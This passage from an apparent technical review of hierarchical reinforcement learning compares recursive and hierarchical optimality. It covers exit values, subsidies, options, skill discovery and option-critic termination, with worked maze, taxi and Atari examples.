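Such faults are harder to spot in larger problems. Dietterich also rebuilt a maze of hallways and intersections designed by Ron Parr, in which one subtask takes the agent from a hallway into an intersection. He had to specify that this intersection must be different from the one the agent had just left. Otherwise the learned policy would always take one step backwards, since that was the easiest way to finish the subtask. Parr's method, which learns the best policy for the hierarchy as a whole, didn't need this rule, because stepping back brings the agent no nearer to the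 final goal.

### Why accept a recursive optimum?

Dietterich knew about these faults and still recommended recursive optimality because it makes each subtask context-free. The agent can learn a subtask once, without regard to what called it or what comes next, and reuse it anywhere.

In the two-room maze, moving the goal from the top of the right room to the bottom changes which door is best. An Exit policy that always chose the best door would have to depend on the goal's location, and the agent would have to learn it separately for each location. The policy of taking the nearest door sometimes picks the wrong one with either goal location, but it works for both without any new learning.

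In the taxi task, Navigate can ignore whether there is a passenger on board, and Get can ignore where the passenger wants to go. According to Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with no hierarchy has to store 3,000 values for this task. MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask takes account of the full state, but only 632 if each ignores what is irrelevant to it. The hierarchy alone therefore increases storage, and the saving comes from letting subtasks ignore irrelevant parts of the state.

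Dietterich presents this as a direct trade-off. To be hierarchically optimal, a subtask generally has to respond to everything that could affect later rewards, so it can't ignore parts of the state or transfer freely to other tasks. The programmer could correct Exit by setting its subgoal rewards to −2 and −6, the true exit values of the two doors. But Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, point out that exit values can take a lot of resources to represent because they depend on all subsequent rewards. As a compromise, the Bayesian optimisation tutorial suggests that the designer give selected subtasks the extra facts they need, such as the final destination, but it warns that those facts may be hard to identify.

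The defence is weaker when subtasks can ignore little information. In Parr's maze they could ignore almost none, and MAXQ stored 52,043 values, while an agent with no hierarchy needed fewer than 16,704. MAXQ still learned about ten times faster. Dietterich could not tell whether it had reached a recursive optimum, but he was sure that a policy he had written by hand, which used information about context, was better than any recursive optimum.

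### Interrupting a subtask

An agent can also learn with a hierarchy and then depart from it when it acts. Dietterich calls this non-hierarchical execution and describes two ways to do it.

One way is to look a single move ahead. Whatever subtask is running, the robot values each possible move by adding the immediate reward to Root's discounted value for the next state, then takes the move with the highest total. At the upper doorway with γ = 0.9, stepping West leads back into the loop and is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10. Stepping towards the goal leads to a square where the goal is nearer than the door, so the existing policy would finish from there. That step is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, so the robot takes it and leaves the loop.

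The global objective can therefore break the loop if the agent uses it directly to choose single moves, but the repair is only partial. At the lower doorway, the goal is six moves away and all the neighbouring squares still lead back into the loop, so looking one move ahead finds no better move. The method also requires the agent to know in advance where each move leads and what it earns, which MAXQ-Q doesn't learn. Dietterich adds that the agent can't simply repeat the improvement, because the new policy probably no longer fits the hierarchy.

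Dietterich's other method uses only the values that MAXQ-Q has learned. After every action, the agent starts again from Root and picks the best option at each level, so it can drop a subtask halfway through. He proves that, if the learned values are correct, this "hierarchical greedy" policy is never worse than the original. It would not help in the two rooms, because Root would still have only one subtask to call, and that subtask's own values would still lead the agent to the nearest exit.

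It does fix excessive commitment to a subtask. Dietterich tested it on a harder version of the taxi task, in which moves sometimes take the taxi in the wrong direction and the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 just after setting off. A strictly hierarchical taxi responds slowly because it continues the trip it has begun. Early in training, the agent still had to commit to its subtasks, because a parent task can learn what a subtask leads to only if the subtask runs to its end. Dietterich therefore let the agent take up to 500 actions before returning to Root, then reduced the limit by 10 after every trial until the agent reconsidered after each action.

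Averaged over 100 runs, MAXQ with context-free subtasks reached the best performance its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 actions. Learning without a hierarchy took roughly twice as long to reach that level, but then continued to the true optimum, which the strict hierarchy could not reach. With greedy execution, MAXQ also reached the true optimum. Its performance dropped temporarily during the switch to greedy execution because the taxi was entering situations for which it had not yet learned good values. It recovered quickly, and learning took no longer overall.

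The second test was a navigation task designed by Leslie Kaelbling, in which the agent travels by way of landmarks between random starts and goals on a ten-by-ten grid. Greedy execution let the agent turn towards the next landmark before reaching the current one, which saved about one move per trip on average. An agent that learned without a hierarchy saved about one move more than that. Dietterich notes that even the best greedy policy for this hierarchy can't match the true optimum.

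## Passing the value of the whole task down to the parts

In Dietterich's two-room maze, the robot took a few extra steps because its exit subtask ignored the rest of the trip. *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning* (Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008) presents a similar maze for a vehicle with a fuel tank, where the same kind of mistake has far worse consequences.

### The tank runs dry in the right room

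The vehicle starts in the left room with a full tank of five units and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal in the right room. Each move uses one unit of fuel and gives a reward of −1, with a further −10 if the tank is already empty. Refilling also gives −1 and is possible only in the left room. The doors are one-way, which prevents the endless loop possible in Dietterich's maze. One subtask is to leave the left room by either door, and the next is to reach the goal.

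MAXQ's policy leaves by the lower door without refilling and earns −50 for the whole trip, which corresponds to ten moves with the last five on an empty tank (10 − 10 − 50). The best policy the hierarchy allows refills in the left room, leaves by the upper door and earns 3, which corresponds to six moves and a refill (10 − 6 − 1).

Suppose the lower door is three moves from the start and seven from the goal, while the upper door is four from the start and two from the goal. These distances are illustrative, but they reproduce both totals. The exit value is the value of the rest of the task from the state in which the subtask ends.

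| Way out of the left room | Reward before the door | Fuel at the door | Exit value | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower door, no refill | −3 | 2 | −47 | −50 |
| Lower door, late refill | −4 | 4 | −27 | −31 |
| Upper door, no refill | −4 | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| Upper door, refill on the way | −5 | 2 to 4 | 8 | 3 |

MAXQ trains the exit subtask only on the reward before the door, where −3 is the best available.

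Once the vehicle has gone through the lower door, no later decision can correct the mistake. The fuel is in the room the vehicle has left, and the door doesn't open from this side. The subtask now running already takes the shortest path to the goal, so it can't be improved. As in Dietterich's maze, Root has no other subtask to call.

Schultink and colleagues point out that MAXQ learns the same policy for the exit subtask whether or not the subtask's state includes the fuel level, because the penalties arrive after the subtask has ended. They compare this to a driver who passes a petrol station with enough fuel to reach the shop but not to get home. If the task is only to drive to the shop, stopping for fuel wastes time.

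### Guessing the exit values and revising them

Adding the true exit values to the exit subtask's reward would correct its policy, as in Dietterich's maze. But those values depend on how the agent will handle the rest of the task, which it may not have worked out yet.

Dean and Lin (1995), in *Decomposition Techniques for Planning in Stochastic Domains*, treat each region of a large planning problem as a separate, small problem. One way to coordinate the regions' solutions is to guess the exit values and solve every region using those guesses. The planner then computes the actual exit values under the resulting policies and uses them as its next guesses. Repeating this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy.

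In the fuel maze, a first guess of zero for every exit gives the −50 policy. Solving the right room gives the true exit values, and the next round sends the vehicle to refill. One revision is enough because the doors are one-way, so the right room's values don't depend on the left room's. If the vehicle could go back and forth, each room's values would depend on the other's and the planner would need more rounds. Solving the rooms repeatedly can take as long as planning without a hierarchy.

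Ron Parr proposed solving each subtask in advance for a set of many possible exit values. The set is chosen so that some combination of the solutions comes as close as desired to the best hierarchical policy, but computing it is slow.

### A third term for everything that comes afterwards

An agent can also learn exit values as it goes. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a method in which a programmer writes a partial program and leaves certain choices open for learning to fill in. The language, ALisp, is the programming language Lisp with a way of marking those choices. The value of a choice has three parts:

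Q = Q_V + Q_C + Q_E

MAXQ uses two terms, Q_V for the expected reward during the chosen action and Q_C for the expected reward during the rest of the subtask. A third term, Q_E, adds the expected reward between the end of the subtask and the end of the whole task.

At the start of the fuel maze, the two policies that Schultink and colleagues compare have these values, using the distances above:

lower door, no refill: −1 − 2 − 47 = −50

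upper door, with a refill: −1 − 4 + 8 = 3

Without Q_E, the comparison is −3 against −5, and the vehicle leaves the room without refilling. With Q_E, the vehicle makes every choice at every level by comparing the total reward for the task.

Q_E is hard to learn, though. Marthi and colleagues give the example of a taxi that serves one passenger after another. When the taxi chooses a direction at a junction, Q_E includes the fares from the current passenger and all later ones. Q_E may therefore depend on nearly every variable in the problem, in which case the number of values to learn grows exponentially with the number of variables.

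Their own algorithm, HOCQ, avoids storing Q_E. A parent subtask already has estimates of what the states after its child are worth, so it can pass those estimates down whenever it calls the child. The child has to learn only how likely each of its choices is to lead to each exit:

Q_E(s, a) = sum over exits e of P(e | s, a) × V_parent(e)

Marthi and colleagues tested HOCQ on a taxi that chooses between two waiting passengers in a six-by-six grid, a problem with 15,552 states. A recursively optimal learner settled on a slightly worse policy because it was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places. It counted the generous fare in full but not the taxi's poor position afterwards. HOCQ avoided this mistake and did slightly better than the method that learns Q_E directly.

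### Bids and subsidies

HOCQ's subtasks still need substantial access to one another's value functions. In Economic Hierarchical Q-learning (EHQ), Schultink and colleagues replace that access with two payments. When a child subtask takes control, it pays its parent a bid equal to its expected total reward. When it finishes, the parent pays it a subsidy that depends on the state it ends in. They compare this to a car contract that doesn't specify the colour. A buyer who values red can offer extra for it, and the supplier will deliver a red car if the extra payment exceeds the extra cost.

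The subsidy for an exit is the amount by which it beats the worst exit the child can reach:

subsidy(e) = V_parent(e) − min over reachable exits e′ of V_parent(e′)

With the distances assumed above, the worst exit is the lower door with an empty tank. From there the vehicle makes seven moves without fuel, so the exit value is 10 − 7 − 70 = −67. The upper door with at least two units of fuel has an exit value of 8, so its subsidy is 8 + 67 = 75. The subsidy for the lower door with two units is −47 + 67 = 20.

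The exit subtask can now earn −3 + 20 = 17 by its old route, or −5 + 75 = 70 by refilling and using the upper door. It refills. Its bid is therefore 70, and the accounts come out as follows:

exit subtask: −70 − 5 + 75 = 0

Root: 70 − 75 + 8 = 3

The subtask ends with nothing, and Root ends with the value of the whole trip. The size of the subsidy doesn't change what Root ends with, because any excess comes back in the bid. Only the differences between exits affect what the vehicle does.

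For every route in the table, the subtask's earnings before the bid equal the whole-trip total plus 67, so they rank the routes exactly as the task reward does. "Leave the left room" still determines when the subtask ends, but it no longer determines what counts as doing it well. In the courier example, the driver would still receive one stop at a time, but would also get a bonus for arriving with enough fuel for the afternoon.

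Schultink and colleagues found that EHQ reached the better policy in the fuel maze within about 5,000 actions, while MAXQ stayed with the worse one. The subsidies EHQ learned were not quite correct, but they only had to be close enough to make the right exit the most rewarding.

There is no proof that EHQ will always do this. If the subsidies settle, each subtask has a fixed reward and EHQ reduces to MAXQ, which converges to a recursive optimum. Schultink and colleagues leave open whether the subsidies settle at values that make this optimum hierarchically optimal.

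Their larger experiment is inconclusive too. They gave Dietterich's taxi a fuel tank of ten units and added one filling station, which raised the number of states from 500 to 5,500. EHQ did not clearly outperform MAXQ, and it learned more slowly. They attribute the slowness partly to the extra values EHQ stores and partly to the subsidies, which keep changing the subtasks' rewards during learning. They also came to think that the two kinds of optimum hardly differ in this task, and are identical for some starting states. The problem was too large for their non-hierarchical learner, so they had no independent measure of the best possible score. The good evidence for subsidies is therefore limited to one maze with 144 states, which the non-hierarchical learner also solved.

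Schultink and colleagues used one agent for each subtask. The agents bid their true expected reward only because they were programmed to, in order to imitate a competitive market. The researchers note that with real competition, an agent would bid only as much as it needed to win control.

### Keeping the task reward and adding a stopping value

In all these methods, a programmer chooses the subtasks. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask which subtasks an agent should set itself if it will plan with the resulting options. In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent earns the ordinary task reward at every step and, when it stops, a stopping value for the state it is in. In the version they test, the stopping value is that state's estimated value for the main task plus a bonus for some feature, such as being in a hallway.

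Sutton and colleagues' first example has two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal earns 1, and each step in a field of squares between the start and the hallway earns −1. The shortest path to the hallway crosses the field, while the best path goes around it. They gave a planner accurate models of the four single moves and of one option for reaching the hallway. They trained that option either to solve a reward-respecting subtask or simply to take the shortest path.

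The planner found the best policy in every case. Compared with using single moves alone, it was much faster with the reward-respecting option but slower with the shortest-path option. Adding either option gives the planner five possibilities to evaluate at each state instead of four, which could account for some of the slowdown. Because this is true of both options, the difference between them more likely comes from the shortest-path option's route across the field, which is rarely part of a good plan.

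Sutton and colleagues advise against setting the stopping value to the true exit value, because the subtask would then be nearly the same as the main task and solving it would add nothing new. The bonus deliberately makes the subtask slightly wrong for the main task. From squares just beyond the hallway, for instance, their option walks back to the hallway instead of going on to the goal. Similar behaviour made Dietterich's robot loop forever because Root had no alternative, but here the planner can always choose a single move instead of the option.

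The size of the bonus determines how far the subgoal overrides the task. With a bonus weight of 1, the option avoids the field, and with a weight of 100, it takes the shortest path through it. A weight of 10 produces behavior in between and still makes planning faster. With a weight of 0.1, the option comes close to the best policy for the whole task, and planning progresses fastest at first but more slowly later.

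Reward-respecting options again gave the fastest planning in a larger test with four rooms, where moves went in the wrong direction a third of the time. They beat shortest-path options and two other kinds. Planning with single moves alone ended with a slightly higher estimated value, but Sutton and colleagues doubt that this means much, since some of the estimates exceeded the highest possible value.

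### Reaching a goal the wrong way

*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) describes most of these designs as subtasks with a reward for each step and an exit reward that depends on the state where the subtask ends. For an option, the exit reward can be the parent's value for that state. For a subtask of reaching a goal, it can be zero, so that all ways of reaching the goal earn the same exit reward.

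In *A tale of two goals*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) show how that can go wrong even when every goal in the plan is sensible. An expert planner supplies the goals, which are only positions. In one task, a car moves along a corridor at constant speed and can only steer. If it reaches a position at the wrong angle, it hits a wall and stays stuck. The right angle depends on whether the next goal is to the left or the right, so a policy that receives only the current goal can't adjust the car's angle for the next one.

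Their remedy is to also give the policy a later goal and train it on the rewards for every goal up to that one. They compared this with a policy that gets only the current goal and with one that ignores the plan and aims for the final goal. The table gives the share of test runs that succeeded at the end of training, averaged over 50 training runs.

| Task | Current goal only | Current and next goal | Current goal to final goal | Final goal only |
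|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a corridor | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Ball in a maze | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Walking humanoid | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The humanoid trained on the current goal alone may reach it with too wide a step and then be unable to continue. In the other tasks, success rates don't show all the harm from this training. In the maze, the ball reached each goal too fast to turn and bounced off the walls. It took 510 steps on average, compared with 335 for the two-goal policy. The cart slowed down before every intermediate goal as if it had to stop there.

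The column for the final goal alone shows that the global goal cannot replace the plan. The policy given only that goal failed in the maze and with the humanoid because the goal was too far away to learn from.

More surprisingly, using two goals worked at least as well as using the whole sequence. In principle, a policy that takes every later goal into account should do no worse. Serris and colleagues compared the learned values in the corridor task with the returns the policies actually obtained, and found that the estimates became less accurate as the policy looked further ahead. The learned values seem to have reflected only the first few goals. Even in this task, where both policies eventually succeeded every time, the one trained on the full sequence needed about twice as much experience to become reliable.

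The planner in these experiments is an expert and never changes, so somebody has already used the global objective to choose good goals. The results therefore don't establish that a lower-level policy needs very little of the global objective. Serris and colleagues acknowledge that two goals may be too few in other environments. They also expect difficulties if the planner learns at the same time as the policy, because each change of plan would change what follows the current goal. A policy that receives both goals explicitly should be less affected, though they haven't tested this.

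Feudal designs usually deal with the problem through the manager, which learns to propose only sequences of goals that a short-sighted worker can complete. That works, but it rules out routes that a better-informed worker could have taken.

### What a subtask can still ignore

The subtasks in these designs work together because each receives something derived from the global objective, whether an exit value, a subsidy or the next goal in a plan. As a result, each has to take more of the world into account. EHQ needs the fuel level, for example, which was irrelevant to MAXQ's exit subtask. Schultink and colleagues note that if EHQ ignored it, EHQ would end up with the same poor policy as MAXQ.

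Marthi and colleagues show that a subtask needs exit values only for variables that it affects and that matter to its parent task. A taxi driver who owns shares can ignore the stock market when choosing a turn, even if share prices affect the driver's future wealth, because no turn changes them. In the plain taxi task, driving to a given place always ends in that place with everything else unchanged, so Q_E is the same for every choice along the way and a context-free subtask loses nothing by leaving it out. If the taxi has a fuel tank, the subtask can no longer safely ignore Q_E, because the route affects how much fuel is left.

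It can be hard to tell what a subtask can safely ignore. Marthi and colleagues imagine a city where heavy traffic leads to a toll after each taxi ride. Traffic doesn't affect how fast the taxi moves, but it can still affect which route is best. If traffic changes from minute to minute and the taxi will soon have to choose between a slow, safe road and a fast one with cliffs, the fast road may be worth the risk when traffic is building up. Marthi and colleagues found no exact way to keep the subtask simple in this case and suggest approximations.

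Subtask policies also become harder to reuse, which is why Dietterich preferred context-free subtasks. If the goal in the fuel maze moved next to the lower door, EHQ would have to learn new subsidies and then a new exit policy.

Some designers therefore keep the task reward out of their subtasks. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent whose options learn without that reward. The paper argues that where rewards are rare, methods that build subtasks from reward have nothing to build them from. The task reward trains only Wayfarer's main network, which estimates what each option is worth. The reward still affects the options indirectly, because the network's choices among them determine what experience the options learn from.

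## Options: skills fixed in advance and skills trained on the task reward

Wayfarer does not use the task reward to train its skills, while other agents use it to train every level, including the rules for when a skill should stop. Designers of both kinds of agent usually describe the skills as options, and the theory of options shows how much a controller can achieve with skills it had no part in training.

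### Choosing among skills of different lengths

In the definition that Sutton and colleagues gave in 1999, an option has three components. The initiation set contains the states where the option may start, the policy chooses actions while it runs, and the termination rule gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door could start wherever there is a door, would reach for the knob and turn it, and would stop once the door was open. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a controller can compare actions and longer skills by the same rule:

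V(s) = max over options o that can start in s of E[ r + γ^k V(s′) ]

Here k is the number of steps the option takes, r is the discounted reward from those steps, and s′ is the state where the option stops. E is the average over all random quantities, including k. At the crossroads in the delivery example, one option can cover both steps to the pharmacy. The controller compares that option's value of 9 with the bakery's 4 and finds the best route without computing the value of the bridge.

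This equation includes only the task reward each option collects, how long the option takes and where it leaves the agent, so the controller can choose among options without using their own goals.

Sutton and colleagues prove that adding a fixed set of options to a task produces a semi-Markov decision process, a well-understood type of problem in which actions can take any number of steps. Q-learning over the options therefore converges to the best values that the set allows, under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning. Because the options' own policies don't change, this guarantees hierarchical optimality, which is stronger than MAXQ's guarantee. The options' policies may still be poor. If the set also includes every one-step action, the best policy is as good as the best one without a hierarchy, since the controller can choose one-step actions whenever they are better.

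An example with four rooms joined by hallways illustrates both results. Each room has two options, one leading to each of its hallways, and each move has a one-in-three chance of going in the wrong direction. When the goal was in a hallway, a planner that used only these eight options found an optimal policy in two rounds of calculation, while a planner that used single actions had correct values only for squares close to the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, no option led to it, but a planner that used both options and single actions had nearly correct values everywhere after four rounds.

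### A robot that seems to want doors

Sutton and colleagues also trained an agent with only the hallway options when the goal was in the middle of a room. The best it could do was run between hallways and occasionally reach the goal when a move went in the wrong direction. An observer could reasonably think that the agent wanted to reach hallways.

A smaller example shows where this inference goes wrong. Suppose a robot's only skills are walking to the west, east and north doors of a room. A charging pad lies beside the path between the west and east doors. The floor is slippery, so each walk between those two doors has a 20% chance of ending on the pad, while a walk to or from the north door has a 5% chance. Reaching the pad earns 10 and ends the task, and each walk discounts later rewards by 0.9. If V is the value of pacing between the west and east doors, then:

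V = 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × V), which gives V ≈ 6.4

Pacing between the west and north doors would be worth only about 3.1, so the controller paces between west and east.

An observer who records each of the robot's attempted moves finds that every one is aimed at a door. The robot passes right by the pad without turning towards it, and it turns round whenever it reaches a door. The observer concludes that the robot likes visiting the west and east doors and doesn't care about the pad. If somebody then moves the pad to the path between the north and east doors, the controller learns the new values and starts pacing between those doors, although the observer expected no change.

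Another observer records which skill the robot chooses at each door, not the individual moves. If this observer also knows how likely each walk is to end on the pad, one goal explains both patterns. The controller ranks outcomes by whether and how soon the robot reaches the pad, whichever skill is running, so its objective is context-invariant. The moves seem to serve a different goal only because the robot has no skill for walking to the pad.

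### Stopping a skill early

A controller that has learned the value of each option can also stop one before it finishes. After every step, it compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again has the higher value. Both values are measured in task reward, so the controller does not consider the option's own goal when deciding.

Sutton and colleagues prove that interruption never lowers the value of any state, and raises it wherever an interruption might follow. To see why, suppose the controller interrupts only the current option and then returns to its old policy. Nothing changes before the interruption, and at that point the agent exchanges a lower value for a higher one. Applying the same argument to each later option covers the whole run. (Dietterich's greedy execution of MAXQ uses the same principle.)

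In one test, an agent had to cross an open space using seven options, each of which headed straight for a landmark and worked only near it. Running every option to its end took 600 steps. When the agent could interrupt an option before it ended, it cut the corners and took 474 steps. The best possible route took 425.

Another test required moving a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brought the mass to rest at position 1, and another could take it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at 2. Without interruption, the mass slowed almost to a standstill at 1, which served the first option's goal but not the task, and the whole move took over 200 steps. With interruption, it took 121.

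Interruption would also make the robot with the charging pad turn back as soon as it missed the pad, and the first observer would probably guess what it was looking for.

### Learning skills before there is a task

Designers supplied the skills in all these examples. In unsupervised skill discovery, the agent learns its own skills without a task reward. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the standard historical method, which is designed to produce skills that visit different states.

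At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill number at random and follows that skill to the end. A second network, the discriminator, receives each state the agent visits and estimates which skill is running. The agent earns a reward for visiting states that make this easy:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here z is the skill number, p(z) is the chance of drawing it, and q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct number in state s. With four skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the state contains no information about the skill, q is also 0.25 and the reward is 0. If the discriminator assigns the correct skill a probability of 90%, the reward is about 1.28, and if it assigns only 5%, the reward is about −1.61. Training makes the discriminator more accurate and the skills easier to tell apart, and then the agent draws another number.

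Each skill also earns a bonus for acting randomly. To collect it without losing the main reward, a skill has to reach a region where random movement won't lead to states that another skill visits. The discriminator uses states, not actions, so a robot arm gets no extra reward for gripping a cup harder if the cup doesn't move.

DIAYN trains all its skills on one objective, which measures how different they are and how randomly they act. But this objective doesn't rank outcomes in the world. For instance, swapping two skills' numbers would change where the agent goes under each number but leave the objective's value the same.

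With this method, a simulated robot called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, and to flip and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many curved paths but no straight ones. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a controller on the task reward to choose a new skill every 100 steps for the ant and every 10 steps for the half-cheetah. The ant had to visit five points in a fixed order and earned a reward only on reaching each one, while the half-cheetah had to jump hurdles. The controller did better on both tasks than three learning methods without a hierarchy.

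The ant did better still when the discriminator received only the position of its centre of mass, which favoured skills for travelling. The designers had the task in mind when they chose what counted as a difference between skills, so training used some information about the task even though it did not use the task's reward.

Such guidance is often useful because an agent may learn many distinguishable skills that don't help with later tasks, as Liu warns in the course notes *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. *COLLIE* (2026) describes attempts to avoid wasted exploration by adding prior knowledge, including safety constraints and people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. According to *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026), rewards are still typically based on how much the agent's path reveals about which skill it is using.

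### One library, opposed tasks

The half-cheetah's skills could serve two tasks with opposite rewards. Suppose the first task gives a reward of 1 for every metre forwards and −1 for every metre backwards, and the second does the reverse. Between the controller's choices, suppose one skill moves the half-cheetah 5 metres forwards and another moves it 4 metres backwards. On the first task, the skills yield rewards of 5 and −4, so the controller chooses to run forwards. On the second, they yield −5 and 4, so it chooses to run backwards. The skills are the same in both cases, so examining them wouldn't reveal which task the agent had.

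Eysenbach and colleagues ran a broader test with a point that moves around inside a box. They tested the method on 25 goals spread evenly over the box. Average reward increased with the number of skills available to the controller.

Wayfarer's library consists entirely of pairs of opposed options. As *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* explains, a network learns features of the game that change slowly as the agent plays. In a game with two rooms joined by a door, one feature might be −1 in the left room, 0 at the door and 1 in the right room. One option's reward is the change in the feature, and its partner's is the negative of that change. Going from the left room to the right therefore earns the first option 2 and the second −2, whatever the route. Ignoring discounting, returning to the starting point earns both of them nothing.

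Some slow changes, such as a timer counting down, have nothing to do with the agent. To keep Wayfarer from building skills around them, its network also learns to infer the agent's actions from the agent's observations. This favours features that the agent can control.

Wayfarer's main network can choose single actions as well as options. On ten especially difficult Atari games, using the same settings for each, Wayfarer achieved the best results of any agent that learns from a single stream of experience. It gained most in games that need long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

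However, Wayfarer gradually stops relying on its options. While an option runs, the main network also learns the value of the single actions the option takes. The agent then tends to use options at the edge of the area it has explored and single actions in familiar areas. The main network uses the experience from the options to learn its own policy, trained on the task reward.

### Training every part on the task return

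*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) takes the opposite approach. The designer specifies only the number of options, and the agent learns the controller, the options' policies and their termination rules together, all from the task return, which is the total discounted task reward. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with subgoal rewards, which train an option without regard to how a change in its policy affects the overall objective.

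The termination rule learns by a gradual version of interruption. When the agent reaches a new state s with option o running, training changes the probability of stopping there in proportion to:

−[ Q(s, o) − V(s) ]

Q(s, o) is the value of continuing the option, and V(s) is the average value of letting the controller choose again. The option's advantage is Q(s, o) − V(s). The probability of stopping falls when the advantage is positive and rises when it is negative.

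Bacon and colleagues tested this in the four rooms. The goal was in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered from the move faster than two learners without options. It also learned the first task about as quickly as they did, even though it had to discover its options at the same time. The options became more likely to stop near doorways, although the agent was given no information that doorways were useful.

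After the move, the new task return trained the options as well as the controller, so the options didn't keep the same goals, as DIAYN's skills would have. The faster recovery is evidence that some of what the options had learned, such as how to get from room to room, was still useful.

In four Atari games, option-critic learned eight options from the screen image and beat an earlier agent without options in three of them. When it had only two options in the submarine game *Seaquest*, one came to specialise in moving up and the other in moving down.

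### Why the hierarchy tends to dissolve

Bacon and colleagues found that training options on the return tends to shorten them over time. They had expected this because, in theory, single actions are enough to solve any task of this type.

The termination rule can shrink options to a single step. If the controller always picks the best option, V(s) is that option's value, so the advantage of the current option is never above zero. Training can therefore only raise the option's chance of stopping or leave it unchanged. If one option is worth 10 in some state and another is worth 9.9, the second has an advantage of −0.1 and learns to stop there. Errors in the value estimates can have the same effect on an option that is actually the best. Once every option stops after one step, the controller is choosing single actions and the agent is no longer hierarchical.

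One option can also take over the whole task, which is the opposite failure. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a controller trained together with its skills avoids the bad ones, so those skills get no training and stay bad. DIAYN prevents this by drawing skills with equal probability during training. The same problem occurred without a task reward in an earlier unsupervised method, which learned how often to draw each skill and soon used only a handful.

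An agent can show either failure and still earn a high task return. They count as failures only if the designer wants reusable skills, faster learning or interpretable behaviour. Bacon and colleagues therefore added 0.01 to the advantage in their Atari experiments, so that an option would continue if it was almost as good as the best one.

### Charging the agent for switching

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, give a reason for favouring longer options. Choosing an option takes computation, while following one is cheap, so they subtract a deliberation cost η from the task reward at each switch. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, the average cost per step is:

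(1 − γκ) η

An option that always stops after one step has κ = 0 and receives a penalty of η per step. With γ = 0.99, an option that continues with probability 0.9 receives a penalty of about 0.11η per step.

In the Atari experiments, the probability of stopping an option rose quickly to 100% without the cost, and options lasted longer when it was added. In *Amidar*, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the agent then stopped its options mainly at certain intersections, where it had to choose a direction. The table gives final scores for a version that counts only the immediate cost of a switch.

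| Cost per switch | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate penalty for switching options raised the agent's score, which is its ordinary task reward, in every game. Results were less consistent in a version that also counted penalties for future switches, which produced the highest *Asterix* score, 8,700, but scored zero on *Hero* at one setting. An earlier agent without options scored higher than any figure in the table on three of the four games, though Harb and colleagues warn that its games began from different positions.

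The switching cost also changes what the agent is maximising. Suppose again that two options are worth 10 and 9.9, and the cost is 0.2. Whichever option is running will continue, because switching would gain at most 0.1. The agent can therefore act differently in the same state, and maximising task reward alone wouldn't produce both choices. The combined objective, task reward minus switching costs, is fixed but not context-invariant, because its ranking of the two options depends on which one is already running. The effect is small here but would grow with the cost.

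A fixed cost is also hard to set. Harb and colleagues found that its effect depends on its size relative to the values in each game. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, tried to have the agent learn the cost instead. They show that the agent can't learn a cost that preserves the hierarchy by maximising the return, because every penalty lowers the return and the best cost is therefore always zero.

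Their solution is a separate training target, equal to the amount by which the current option beats its best alternative, or zero if it doesn't. In the example, the option worth 10 gets a switching cost of 0.1 and continues, while the one worth 9.9 gets a switching cost of zero and learns to stop. An option therefore continues only while it is the best available.

Ammoura and colleagues tested the method in a game where the agent guides a ball through a maze of obstacles. After 250 episodes, they moved the target. In the next ten episodes, their agent succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed cost. In a four-rooms test, all the methods they compared reached the goal every time after training, so the main evidence for the learned cost is faster adaptation. They ran each method only ten times. It is also still unknown whether the values and the learned cost always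 settle.

### What counts as a good option

Even with a better termination rule, it remains unclear which skills an agent should have. Klissarov and colleagues report in their survey that researchers still have no clear account of what makes a hierarchy good. Single actions are always enough to represent the best policy, but a fixed set of options may exclude it. For example, an agent with a ready-made skill for opening doors may fail when a door sticks and needs a push and a jiggle. Fixed options may still help the agent find a reasonable solution much sooner. If the agent has to discover the skills itself, they must also save at least as much effort later as it spent finding them.

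Later work has continued both approaches. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) divides recordings of behaviour in games such as *Minecraft* into recurring segments, without using rewards or action labels, and combines the segments into larger skills. In a first test, these skills made later reinforcement learning faster and more stable. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies option-critic's termination rule to models that pass their input to different specialised sub-networks.

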